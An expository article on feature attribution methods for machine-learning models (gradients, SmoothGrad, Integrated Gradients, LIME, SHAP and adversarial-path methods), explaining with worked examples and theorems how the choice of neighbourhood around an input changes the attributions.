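# Neighbourhoods for feature attribution: how the space around an input is defined and what makes it reliable

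## Why feature importance depends on inputs other than the one explained

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache get positive weights, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. A doctor can compare these weights with what she knows about flu before acting on the prediction.

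Here f is the model, x = (x₁, …, x_d) is the input, and f(x) is the output, a single number such as the score for one class. An attribution is a list of d numbers, one per feature, and it can't be worked out from f(x) alone. Suppose a model with two features returns 1.1 at the input (2, 1). The model could be 0.55x₁, 1.1x₂, or a constant 1.1. A sensible attribution would give all the credit to x₁ in the first case, all of it to x₂ in the second, and none to either feature in the third. Telling these models apart requires knowing what they return at other inputs. Reading the formula also provides that information, since a coefficient of 0.55 describes how the output changes when x₁ does.

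*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats asking why a model gave an output as asking what caused it. People commonly answer such questions by imagining the situation with one fact changed, such as whether a driver would have got home safely by another road. John Stuart Mill called the comparison of cases with and without a suspected cause the method of difference, and the paper identifies 26 explanation methods that apply it to features. But most models can't accept an input with a feature missing. An image classifier needs a value at every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another, which creates a new input.

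Let x be the input being explained. A sampled input is any other input at which a method evaluates the model or its gradient. The neighbourhood is the set of inputs around x that the method uses, or the probability distribution it draws them from.

### Four ways of using other inputs

A very small model is enough to show how much the choice matters:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁) + 0.1x₂, explained at the input (2, 1).

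The output rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1, after which x₁ has no effect. It rises slowly with x₂ everywhere. At (2, 1) the output is 1.1. The term min(1, x₁) comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which writes it as a one-unit neural network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) means max(0, z).

The gradient at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rates at which the output changes as one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined an explanation as the gradient of a class probability at the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by the gradient of a class score, which takes a single backward pass through the network. They reasoned that the weights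 of a linear model show which pixels matter, and that a deep network is approximately linear close to the image. The gradient still depends on inputs other than x, though only those arbitrarily close to it, because a derivative is the limit of the rate of change in f between x and ever nearer points. At (2, 1) the gradient is (0, 0.1), so by this measure only x₂ matters. Baehrens and colleagues noted that their explanation becomes a zero vector where the probability is flat.

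**Gradients averaged over noise.** The derivatives of a deep network can swing sharply over tiny distances. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved along a short line between two images that look the same to a person, and the derivatives at a single pixel changed considerably on the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random Gaussian noise to x, takes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results:

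SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²).

Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. These were judgements by eye because there was no correct map to compare with. In the small model, the average for x₁ equals the probability that a noisy copy lands below x₁ = 1. That probability is about 0.02 when σ is 0.5 and about 0.16 when σ is 1, while the average for x₂ stays at 0.1. The ranking of the two features therefore reverses at a σ of about 0.78, even though the model and the input stay the same.

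**Gradients accumulated from a baseline.** A baseline is a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, follows the straight line from the baseline to x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, Integrated Gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. From the baseline (0, 0), the path to (2, 1) runs through the points (2α, α). The slope in x₁ is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is one half. Multiplied by the distance of 2, that gives x₁ an attribution of 1. The slope in x₂ is 0.1 throughout, so the attributions are (1, 0.1). These add up to 1.1, the difference between f(2, 1) and f(0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to the difference in outputs, a property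 called completeness. The method was designed partly to ensure that if x and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives some credit. The plain gradient does not guarantee this.

**Outputs on masked or perturbed inputs.** Other methods use only the model's outputs and need no gradients. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a surrogate, a simple and usually linear model that approximates f near x. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out random selections of them and runs the classifier on each altered picture. It then fits the surrogate to the classifier's outputs, weighting each altered picture z by exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's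 over a stated distribution of inputs.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and credit feature i with its average effect on joining the others:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of features without i. The value function v(S) is the rule for what the model outputs when only the features in S are known. Their method, SHAP, uses the expected output given the known features. A simpler rule fills each gap from a baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the small model returns 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (2, 0), 0.1 at (0, 1) and 1.1 at (2, 1). Adding x₁ raises the output by 1 whether or not x₂ is already present, and adding x₂ raises it by 0.1 in either case. The Shapley values are (1, 0.1), the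 same as Integrated Gradients. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values exactly if one replaces its weights with a particular set and drops the penalty on complexity.

### Where the disagreement comes from

So x₁ is irrelevant according to the gradient, but ten times as important as x₂ according to Integrated Gradients. The results differ because the path from (0, 0) crosses the bend at x₁ = 1, which lies outside the immediate surroundings of (2, 1). Units don't explain the difference. A gradient is a rate of change and Integrated Gradients returns shares of the output, but multiplying the gradient by the feature values to put both in the same units still gives (0, 0.1).

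A box around the input makes this easy to control. With a half-width of 0.5, the box covers values of x₁ from 1.5 to 2.5, and every point in it lies on the flat part. With a half-width of 1.5, it covers 0.5 to 3.5, and a sixth of it lies below the bend. The table shows the importance of x₁ when one draws points evenly from the box and either averages the gradients or fits an unweighted linear surrogate by least squares. The importance of x₂ is 0.1 in every case.

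| Half-width of box | Share of box below the bend | Average gradient for x₁ | Surrogate's coefficient for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

In the middle row, the two procedures use the same box but rank the features differently, so the ranking depends on the procedure as well as the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood still matters, because with the smallest box neither procedure could have found any effect of x₁.

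Moving the baseline has a similar effect. If Integrated Gradients starts from (1.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), the path misses the bend and the attribution is again (0, 0.1). Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a shorter example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Both results are correct, because only x₂ changes on the path from (1, 0), so only x₂ can receive credit there.

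Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show the same dependence when a distribution of reference inputs replaces a single baseline. Their toy model recommends hiring an applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In their invented population, 90% are male and half are good lifters. To explain why the model recommends a man who lifts well, one version of the Shapley calculation fills in missing features with values from that population. It assigns 0.05 to his sex and 0.45 to his lifting, although the model treats the two conditions identically. His sex gets the lower score because a random member of the population is usually male too, so replacing this feature seldom changes anything. If the replacement values are instead drawn so that all four combinations of male or not and good lifter or not are equally likely, each feature gets 0.375.

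Merrick and Taly conclude that an attribution explains a prediction in contrast to particular other inputs, and that whoever wants the explanation should choose those inputs deliberately. Someone whose loan application a model has rejected probably wants it compared with accepted applications rather than other rejected ones.

A method can go wrong by reaching too far from the input as well as by not reaching far enough. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative, and x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. For an input with negative x₆, changing x₃ alone cannot alter the output. The Shapley calculation can still give x₃ credit, in proportion to how far x₃ lies from its average, because some of the sampled inputs have a positive x₆ and so bring in the other formula. This happens even when the features are independent and the computation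 is exact, so neither correlation nor sampling error is the cause. Amoukou and Brunel find that LIME has the same problem. Their objection does not apply directly to min(1, x₁), where x₁ itself determines which side of the bend the input is on.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats LIME, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and five other methods as approximations of the model over different neighbourhoods. It concludes that no explanation is best until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

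### Real data and the space around them

Most points in input space look nothing like real inputs. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and a random point in that space almost certainly looks like static. Natural images are thought to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built a set of handwritten digits of this size that lie on a ten-dimensional surface. The tangent space at an image on such a surface is the set of directions in which a slight change still gives a natural image. Adding random noise moves the image almost entirely in other directions.

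An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the model's training data. Sampled inputs can easily be out-of-distribution, such as a photograph with grey patches or a table row that combines one person's age with another's years of employment. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that mixtures of input and baseline could produce misleading attributions for this reason, and researchers still dispute how much this matters. In the small model, if every real case had x₁ above 1.5, the credit of 1 that x₁ receives from the baseline (0, 0) would come entirely from a region without data. In *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024), Zhu and colleagues instead use "out-of-distribution" to describe inputs on which the model's decision changes, however realistic they are.

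Researchers have asked for four main properties in a neighbourhood. Size is how far from x the sampled inputs may lie, and closeness to data is how near they stay to the data manifold. Decision preservation means that the model predicts the same class for every sampled input as for x. Coverage is how fully the sampled inputs span the directions and ranges in which the model's output can change within the neighbourhood.

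## How a neighbourhood is defined formally

Size, closeness to data, decision preservation and coverage are properties of a set of sampled inputs, so the set must be defined before they can be measured. Existing methods define it in six main ways.

The simplest kind of neighbourhood is a region around the input x. The ball of radius r, {z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ r}, contains every input z no further than r from x. A box, {z : |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ hᵢ for every i}, gives each feature its own range, which helps with tabular data, where one column may hold ages and another incomes. The local space of Zhu and colleagues is a box with an added condition on the model's decision. A region specifies which inputs count but not how often to sample each one, so a method that averages over a region also needs a distribution, such as the uniform distribution.

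A noise distribution can define a neighbourhood by setting how likely each point around the input x is to be sampled. SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise, which has no boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each of d features, a typical sample lies about σ√d away from x. For an image of 1,024 pixels and a σ of 0.1, that distance is 3.2, so almost no samples fall close to the image, even though the distribution is centred on it.

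Another option is to collect points first and then weight each by its distance from x, as LIME does. The points can also be real records. Sarpong and Commey describe MAPLE, which fits its surrogate to training data and takes the weights from an ensemble of decision trees. Closeness then depends on what the trees have learned about prediction, so two records with quite different values in an unimportant column can still count as neighbours.

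A mask m is a list of d zeros and ones that switches features on and off. The sampled input is m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x′, where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature and x′ is the baseline. The 2^d possible inputs are the corners of the box that has x and x′ at opposite corners, so a method that uses only masks never evaluates the model inside that box.

A path is a curve γ(α) that runs from γ(0) = x′ to γ(1) = x. A path method credits feature i with

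∫₀¹ [∂f(γ(α))/∂xᵢ] γᵢ′(α) dα,

where γᵢ′ is the rate at which the path moves in that feature. Every path between the same two endpoints gives the same total, f(x) − f(x′), but the division among features depends on the route. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) splits the credit for the product x₁x₂ equally, but a path that raises x₁ to 1 first and x₂ afterwards gives x₁ nothing, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ begins to move.

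Finally, one can divide the input space into non-overlapping cells and define the neighbourhood of x as the cell that contains it. All inputs in a cell then share a neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood of an input near a boundary can exclude some nearby inputs while including more distant ones. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) starts with this case, using one simple model per cell, and then covers overlapping neighbourhoods.

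### Explanation as fitting a simple model

Han and colleagues bring most of these forms under one definition, which they call local function approximation. It requires four choices: a class G of simple models, a distribution Z of random noise ξ, an operation ⊕ that combines the noise with x, and a loss ℓ that measures how far apart two models are. Write x_ξ = x ⊕ ξ for the sampled input. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average loss:

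g* = argmin over g in G of E_{ξ∼Z}[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)].

A loss is valid if its average is zero exactly when f and g return the same output at every sampled input that Z can produce. Some attribution maps show the size of each derivative but not its sign. The corresponding loss isn't valid, because it can be zero when the model is −2x₁ and the surrogate is 2x₁. Validity concerns only perfect fits, and usually no simple model fits perfectly. Two valid losses can then lead to different surrogates over the same neighbourhood.

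When the surrogate is linear, g(x) = w·x, its weights w are the attribution, and different choices of neighbourhood and loss give eight methods. Among these, C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise instead of switching features off, and KernelSHAP is the regression version of SHAP. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how much the output changes. Gradient × Input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value.

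| Method | Sampled input | Distribution of the noise ξ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x + ξ | Gaussian, with σ shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | x + ξ | Gaussian | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | x + ξ | Gaussian | Squared error |
| Gradient × Input | ξx | Uniform between a and 1, with a rising to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | ξx | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
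| LIME | ξ ⊙ x | Masks, weighted by an exponential kernel | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | ξ ⊙ x | Masks, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | ξ ⊙ x | Masks that single out one feature | Squared error on the change in output |

The baseline in the last five rows is zero. Any other baseline fits the same scheme if one measures each feature from that baseline.

LIME works by weighting, but it can be treated here as a distribution because drawing masks evenly and weighting each by π gives the same average as drawing them with probability proportional to π. Han and colleagues also argue that fitting a surrogate is an ordinary machine-learning problem, so one should tune it on some of the sampled inputs and check it on others. They know of no LIME implementation that does this, so a surrogate may fit the few samples it was trained on but fit other inputs poorly.

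The Shapley kernel stretches the word "neighbourhood" furthest. For a mask that keeps k of d features, its weight is

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With four features the weights are 0.25 for k = 1, 0.125 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 3. An input that keeps one of its four features therefore counts as much as an input that keeps three. For the empty and full masks the weight is infinite, and KernelSHAP forces the surrogate to match the model there. LIME's weights fall with distance from x, while KernelSHAP gives the baseline and x equal standing.

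Some well-known methods do not fit in the table. DeepLIFT, for instance, changes the rules for passing gradients back through a network, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions. The attributions therefore cannot be interpreted as an approximation of the function.

### Why averaging gradients counts as fitting

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average derivatives and never fit anything explicitly. They belong in the table because of the gradient-matching loss, the squared distance between the model's gradient and the surrogate's:

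ℓ = ‖∇_ξ f(x_ξ) − ∇_ξ g(ξ)‖².

SmoothGrad can be derived by fitting a linear surrogate to the model's gradients around x. Each sampled input is x + ξ, where ξ is noise, so the model's gradient with respect to ξ is ∇f(x + ξ). The surrogate has the same gradient w everywhere. The w with the smallest average squared distance to the sampled gradients is their mean, which is the SmoothGrad formula. This match is exact for any given set of noisy copies, however few. As the noise level σ shrinks to zero, the result becomes the plain gradient.

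For Integrated Gradients, the sampled input is ξ ⊙ x. By the chain rule, the model's gradient with respect to ξ is x ⊙ ∇f(ξ ⊙ x). The best w is again the mean of this gradient, which is x multiplied by the average gradient between 0 and x. This equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The derivation works only if all components of ξ take the same random value, so that the sampled inputs stay on the straight line from 0 to x. Independent values would spread the inputs throughout the box between 0 and x and produce a different attribution.

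Matching gradients can't determine the surrogate's constant term, since f and f + 7 have identical gradients. Han and colleagues therefore call the loss valid up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect an attribution, which uses only the weights.

The choice of loss matters less for Gaussian noise than for other kinds. By Stein's lemma, E[f(x + ξ)ξ] equals σ² E[∇f(x + ξ)] when ξ is Gaussian, so the least-squares weights of C-LIME equal SmoothGrad's in the limit of many samples. Gaussian noise would therefore have removed the difference between the two procedures that appeared in the box around (2, 1).

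### Three correct answers for x³

The function f(x) = x³ at x = 1 has only one feature, so all the disagreement between methods comes from where they sample.

- The gradient is 3x², which is 3 at x = 1.
- SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives E[3(1 + ε)²] = 3(1 + σ²) = 3.75.
- Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 1 × ∫₀¹ 3α² dα = 1.

The table gives the average gradient-matching loss of each slope over each neighbourhood.

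| Slope | At x = 1 only | Gaussian around 1, σ = 0.5 | Line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (gradient) | 0 | 10.69 | 4.80 |
| 3.75 (SmoothGrad) | 0.56 | 10.13 | 8.36 |
| 1 (Integrated Gradients) | 4.00 | 17.69 | 0.80 |

Each slope has the lowest loss in its own column, so each is correct for its own neighbourhood. Raising x from 1 to 1.01 adds 0.0303 to the output. The slope of 3 predicts an increase of 0.03, which is closer than the 0.01 predicted by the slope of 1. Lowering x from 1 to 0 reduces the output by exactly 1, as the slope of 1 predicts, while the slope of 3 overestimates the decrease by a factor of three.

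The best-fitting slope can still fit poorly. For the Gaussian neighbourhood, the best slope has a loss of 10.13, because the true slope goes from 0 at x = 0 to 12 at x = 2 and no single number describes it well. Readers can't see this if the attribution is reported without its loss.

The shape of the distribution also matters. A uniform distribution centred on 1 with the same standard deviation of 0.5 also gives an average gradient of 3.75, but a least-squares line through the outputs has a slope of 3.45. The answer therefore depends on the distribution and the loss as well as the size of the noise.

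### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues turn this dependence into a theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve over the whole input space:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over z of ℓ(f, g, z).

If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout a neighbourhood Z₁ of x, then some other neighbourhood Z₂ of x contains a point where the loss of g* is at least d(f, G). This result is called a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results in learning theory.

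The proof constructs Z₂ from z*, the point in the whole input space where g* has its largest loss. Z₂ is the uniform distribution along the straight line from x to z*. Since this line includes z*, the largest loss of g* on Z₂ equals its largest loss anywhere. That loss is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case loss any simple model can achieve.

The model x³ on the interval from 0 to 2 has the tangent line 3x − 2 at x = 1. If loss is absolute error, the tangent's loss is largest at x = 2, where it gives 4 and the model gives 8. The second neighbourhood, the interval from 1 to 2, contains this error of 4. The best straight line for the interval from 0 to 2 has a maximum error of 1.54, so the theorem guarantees an error of at least that much.

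The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The proof chooses Z₂ to make the explanation inaccurate, whether or not anyone cares about z*. For an image classifier, z* could be random noise. The proof also doesn't use ε. It would work for any simple model, however someone arrived at it, because a simple function can't match a complicated one everywhere. The guarantee also applies to the error at the worst point in Z₂, not the average error. Over the interval from 1 to 2, the tangent's average error is 1.25, which is below the guaranteed 1.54. The theorem does rule out claiming that an attribution is best without mentioning a neighbourhood.

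In a perturbation experiment by Han and colleagues, the methods that did best in each test were those whose own neighbourhood resembled the perturbation used. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 test cases, they altered the features each method had ranked as least important and measured the change in output, which should be small if the ranking is right. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when those features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added. Part of this result is nearly automatic, because Gradient × Input gives a low score to any feature that is already close to zero, and setting such a feature to zero changes the output little.

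If f belongs to G, then d(f, G) is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. Han and colleagues use this case to compare methods, arguing that a linear surrogate should recover the weights of a linear model. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient do so, both in theory and in a test with linear regression on the same data. The five methods that multiply the input by noise or masks instead return each weight times the feature's value. For the model 3x₁ at x₁ = 2, they give 6, while the gradient gives 3. This happens because their surrogates take the noise ξ as input rather than x_ξ. Using x_ξ instead fixes the problem for linear models.

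Whether it is a fault depends on whether one wants to predict the effect of a small change, which requires the 3, or to divide the output of 6 among the features, which requires the 6. Han and colleagues recommend additive noise for continuous data, but that advice follows only if one accepts approximation as the goal.

Masks have a more serious limitation that changing the loss can't fix. The model sin(πx) returns 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that samples only those two inputs can't distinguish it from a model that always returns 0, even though the slope of sin(πx) at x = 1 is −π.

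### Regions judged by real data

The framework scores a surrogate on noise that the method itself generates. Li and colleagues write the usual measure of fidelity in the same spirit. Each input x has a neighbourhood distribution N_x and an explanation g_x, and neighbourhood fidelity is the average error

E_{x∼D} E_{z∼N_x} [(f(z) − g_x(z))²],

where D is the distribution of real data. Lower values mean a better fit. If N_x is Gaussian noise, the inputs z may look nothing like data, and an explanation can score well by fitting the model's erratic behaviour in places that no real case ever reaches.

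Their alternative, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, swaps the roles of the two inputs. It takes a real input x, draws a nearby z, and checks how well the explanation computed at z predicts the output at x. The predictions being tested are therefore always about real inputs, but the explanations belong to altered inputs, which may be unrealistic.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, go further and count only real data on both sides. They consider a classifier f that returns +1 or −1 and define a local explanation at x as a pair (R_x, g_x). R_x is a region containing x, and g_x is a simple classifier meant to agree with f inside it. Two numbers describe the pair. The local loss is the share of real data in the region on which the two classifiers disagree:

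L(x) = Pr_{z∼D}[g_x(z) ≠ f(z) | z ∈ R_x].

The local mass is the share of all real data that the region contains:

Λ(x) = Pr_{z∼D}[z ∈ R_x].

Suppose the data have one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and f returns +1 above 0.6 and −1 otherwise. For x = 0.5, let the region run from 0.3 to 0.7 and let g_x always return −1. The region holds 40% of the data, so the local mass is 0.4, and g_x is wrong on a quarter of that data, so the local loss is 0.25. Shrinking the region to 0.4–0.6 reduces the loss to 0 and the mass to 0.2. The region doesn't have to be centred on x, though, and the interval from 0 to 0.6 also has a loss of 0, with a mass of 0.6. The loss on the original region also falls to 0 if g_x instead returns +1 above 0.6 and −1 otherwise.

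The loss and the local mass need to be considered together because a low loss alone is easy to get. If the region is the single point x, a classifier that always outputs f(x) has zero loss but explains nothing. If the region is the whole input space, g_x has to approximate f everywhere. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say the ideal local mass is unclear, and treat it as a property to report rather than a score to maximise.

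*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) addresses the same weakness differently, by calling an explanation informative only if it narrows down the model's possible behaviour more than the prediction alone does. A tautology can be perfectly faithful to a model without being informative. The same is true of the gradient of a piecewise constant model, such as a decision tree, because that gradient is zero almost everywhere for every such model.

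Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg judge a method over a whole dataset by setting a tolerance γ and reporting the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ, because a plain average would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. They also prove that an outside auditor who sees only data, predictions and explanations needs a number of cases roughly inversely proportional to the smallest local mass. If a region holds one record in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten records from it. In high dimensions, the mass can be so small that no realistic sample would contain even a second record from the region.

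Several methods fit this definition. Anchors explains a prediction with a rule such as "age above 40 and income below 30,000", which gives a box and a constant classifier. It assigns no number to individual features, so the definition covers more than attribution. Gradient methods correspond to a small ball and a linear classifier, but they don't specify the ball's radius, which is needed to calculate the loss and the mass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave out Shapley values because they see no clear region or local classifier for them. Han and colleagues could include KernelSHAP because their framework needs only a distribution over masks, which may extend to the baseline.

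### What complete and linear methods can fail to reveal nearby

One objection to the no-free-lunch theorem is that its second neighbourhood may be irrelevant to the user. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, avoid this objection by fixing the neighbourhood of interest in advance and asking whether an attribution reveals how the model behaves close to x. They prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing. Neural networks easily meet the richness condition, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

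Completeness here allows a distribution of baselines, in which case the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′). Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's attributions. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution therefore depends only on that feature's function.

Three models of a single feature show the problem. Explain each at x = 2 with a baseline of 0:

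- min(1, x), which is flat near 2;
- x/2, which rises near 2 with a slope of ½;
- min(x, 3 − x), which falls near 2 with a slope of −1.

All three functions return 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in each case. If the output is a credit score and the applicant wants to raise it by increasing x slightly, the change has no effect under one function, raises the score under another and lowers it under the third, even though the attribution is the same.

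The general argument extends this construction by holding the model fixed within a distance δ of x and, further out, raising or lowering one feature's function until its average over the baseline distribution reaches any chosen value. The attribution changes with that average, so it can take any value regardless of how the model behaves near x. A model that rises near x and a model that falls there can therefore have identical attributions, and any rule for reading attributions must treat them alike. If the rule labels the rising model "rising" with probability p, it also labels the falling one "rising" with probability p. Its success rates on the two models are then p and 1 − p, which add up to 1, as they would with random guessing.

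The construction requires a class of models flexible enough to contain the bent versions. Piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent, are sufficient. The baseline distribution must also put weight outside the distance δ, since otherwise there is nowhere to bend the function without changing the behaviour of interest. For SHAP, the theorems cover the version that fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, but not conditional value functions, which take the known features into account.

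The attribution of 1 is correct, since each model returns 1 more at x = 2 than at the baseline, but it is a mistake to use a comparison with a distant baseline as evidence about the slope nearby. The result concerns what an attribution can guarantee, and it doesn't show that every trained network is as awkward as the bent examples. Someone who knows that a model is nearly linear can infer more from its attributions.

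The plain gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can succeed where complete and linear methods fail. In the example, its values for the three models are 0, ½ and −1, which distinguish them. However, the gradient only describes a model very close to the input, so the value of 0 doesn't reveal the bend at x = 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task concretely before choosing a method. They find that once the task is concrete, evaluating the model several times can outperform many more complex attribution methods. For example, an applicant who wants to know what happens when x rises from 2 to 2.1 can run the model at 2.1, where the three examples return 1, 1.05 and 0.9.

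## A box around the input in which the decision holds

Some attribution methods deliberately sample inputs that the model assigns to a different class from x. In *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, Zhiyu Zhu, Zhibo Jin, Jiayu Zhang and Huaming Chen argue that such inputs degrade the attribution, and they propose a box-shaped neighbourhood, the local space, meant to exclude them. Their method, Local Attribution (LA), takes most of its techniques from the methods they criticise.

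### Attribution by adversarial attack

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the model predict a different class. Attackers usually find one with the loss L(x; y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the model's probability for class y. The loss rises as that probability falls. A basic attack repeats the step

x^(t+1) = x^t + α · sign(∇L(x^t; y)).

The sign function turns each partial derivative into +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves by the same small amount α, in whichever direction raises the loss. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any other class counts as a success. A targeted attack moves the input to lower the loss for one chosen class other than the original.

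Adversarial examples are useful for attribution because they can replace the baseline. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, call the choice of baseline in Integrated Gradients arbitrary. An adversarial example, by contrast, depends on the model, and the features that push the input into another class matter to the decision. Multiplying each step of the attack by the gradient and adding up the products gives an attribution, as it does for any other path.

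Three methods work this way. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) uses targeted attacks. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, it accumulates gradients until the model predicts the target class or the steps run out, then averages over several randomly chosen classes. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses an untargeted attack and averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, which partly corrects for curvature. The attack usually finds an adversarial example in 3 to 10 steps. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses transferable attacks, which are designed to work on other models as well as the one under attack, so that the path depends less on the peculiarities of a single network.

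In all three methods, a successful path ends at an input that the model assigns to another class.

### The local space

Zhu and colleagues ask whether an attribution still means anything for such inputs, whose features have changed drastically, and whether one can judge the remaining features after the important ones are gone.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem of drastic change with the input x = [6, 8, 6, 10] and a baseline of zeros. If Integrated Gradients used a single point between the two, it would take the gradient at [3, 4, 3, 5]. The space of possible inputs is far too large for a network to perform well everywhere, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this point would almost never occur as an input in real use. They add that the model's decision does not hold at this point, so the gradient there does not show which features matter at x.

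Zhu and colleagues illustrate the question about missing features with a picture of a cat. The cat's features clearly matter more to the class "cat" than the surroundings do, but once the cat is removed, it is hard to say which part of the surroundings matters most. Since nobody knows which features are important before computing the attribution, they conclude that all features must stay close to their original values.

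They equate out-of-distribution inputs with a changed decision based on earlier work on stable explanations, where an explanation is stable if adding more features to the selected ones leaves the decision unchanged. They infer that the features that sustain a decision also keep an input in-distribution.

That inference doesn't hold for the usual meaning of "out-of-distribution". If x is a photograph of a cat, an ordinary training photograph of a dog would be out-of-distribution, while a patch of static that the model labels "cat" would not. The dog photograph's status would also depend on x, since it would be in-distribution if x were a photograph of another dog. Even [3, 4, 3, 5] need not change the decision. It is x with every feature halved, and if a classifier's scores are linear with no constant term, halving the input halves every score, so the same class still has the highest score.

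Requiring the model's decision to stay the same may still be sensible, since someone who wants to know why the model chose "cat" could reasonably prefer gradients from inputs where it still chooses "cat". But that preference needs a separate justification, because evidence that models behave erratically on unfamiliar data doesn't apply to familiar data from another class.

The local space itself is a box:

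B_ε(x) = {z : |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i}, with εᵢ = xᵢ/s.

A larger s, which Zhu and colleagues call the spatial range, gives a smaller box. With s = 20, the input [6, 8, 6, 10] gets the half-widths [0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5], so its first feature may vary from 5.7 to 6.3 and its last from 9.5 to 10.5. The point [3, 4, 3, 5] is ten half-widths away from the input in every feature.

Zhu and colleagues make the widths proportional to the feature values. They argue that a larger value usually means stronger activation but less sensitivity to change, so the feature can tolerate a larger range. The rule fails for values of zero or below. A feature with the value 0 has no range, and because LA multiplies by the width, that feature receives an importance of exactly 0 however strongly the model responds to it. In an image where black is 0, this applies to every black pixel, even those in the object being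 classified. A negative value makes the box empty, because no distance |zᵢ − xᵢ| can be less than or equal to a negative number. Replacing xᵢ with its absolute value would fix the problem for negative values but not for zero.

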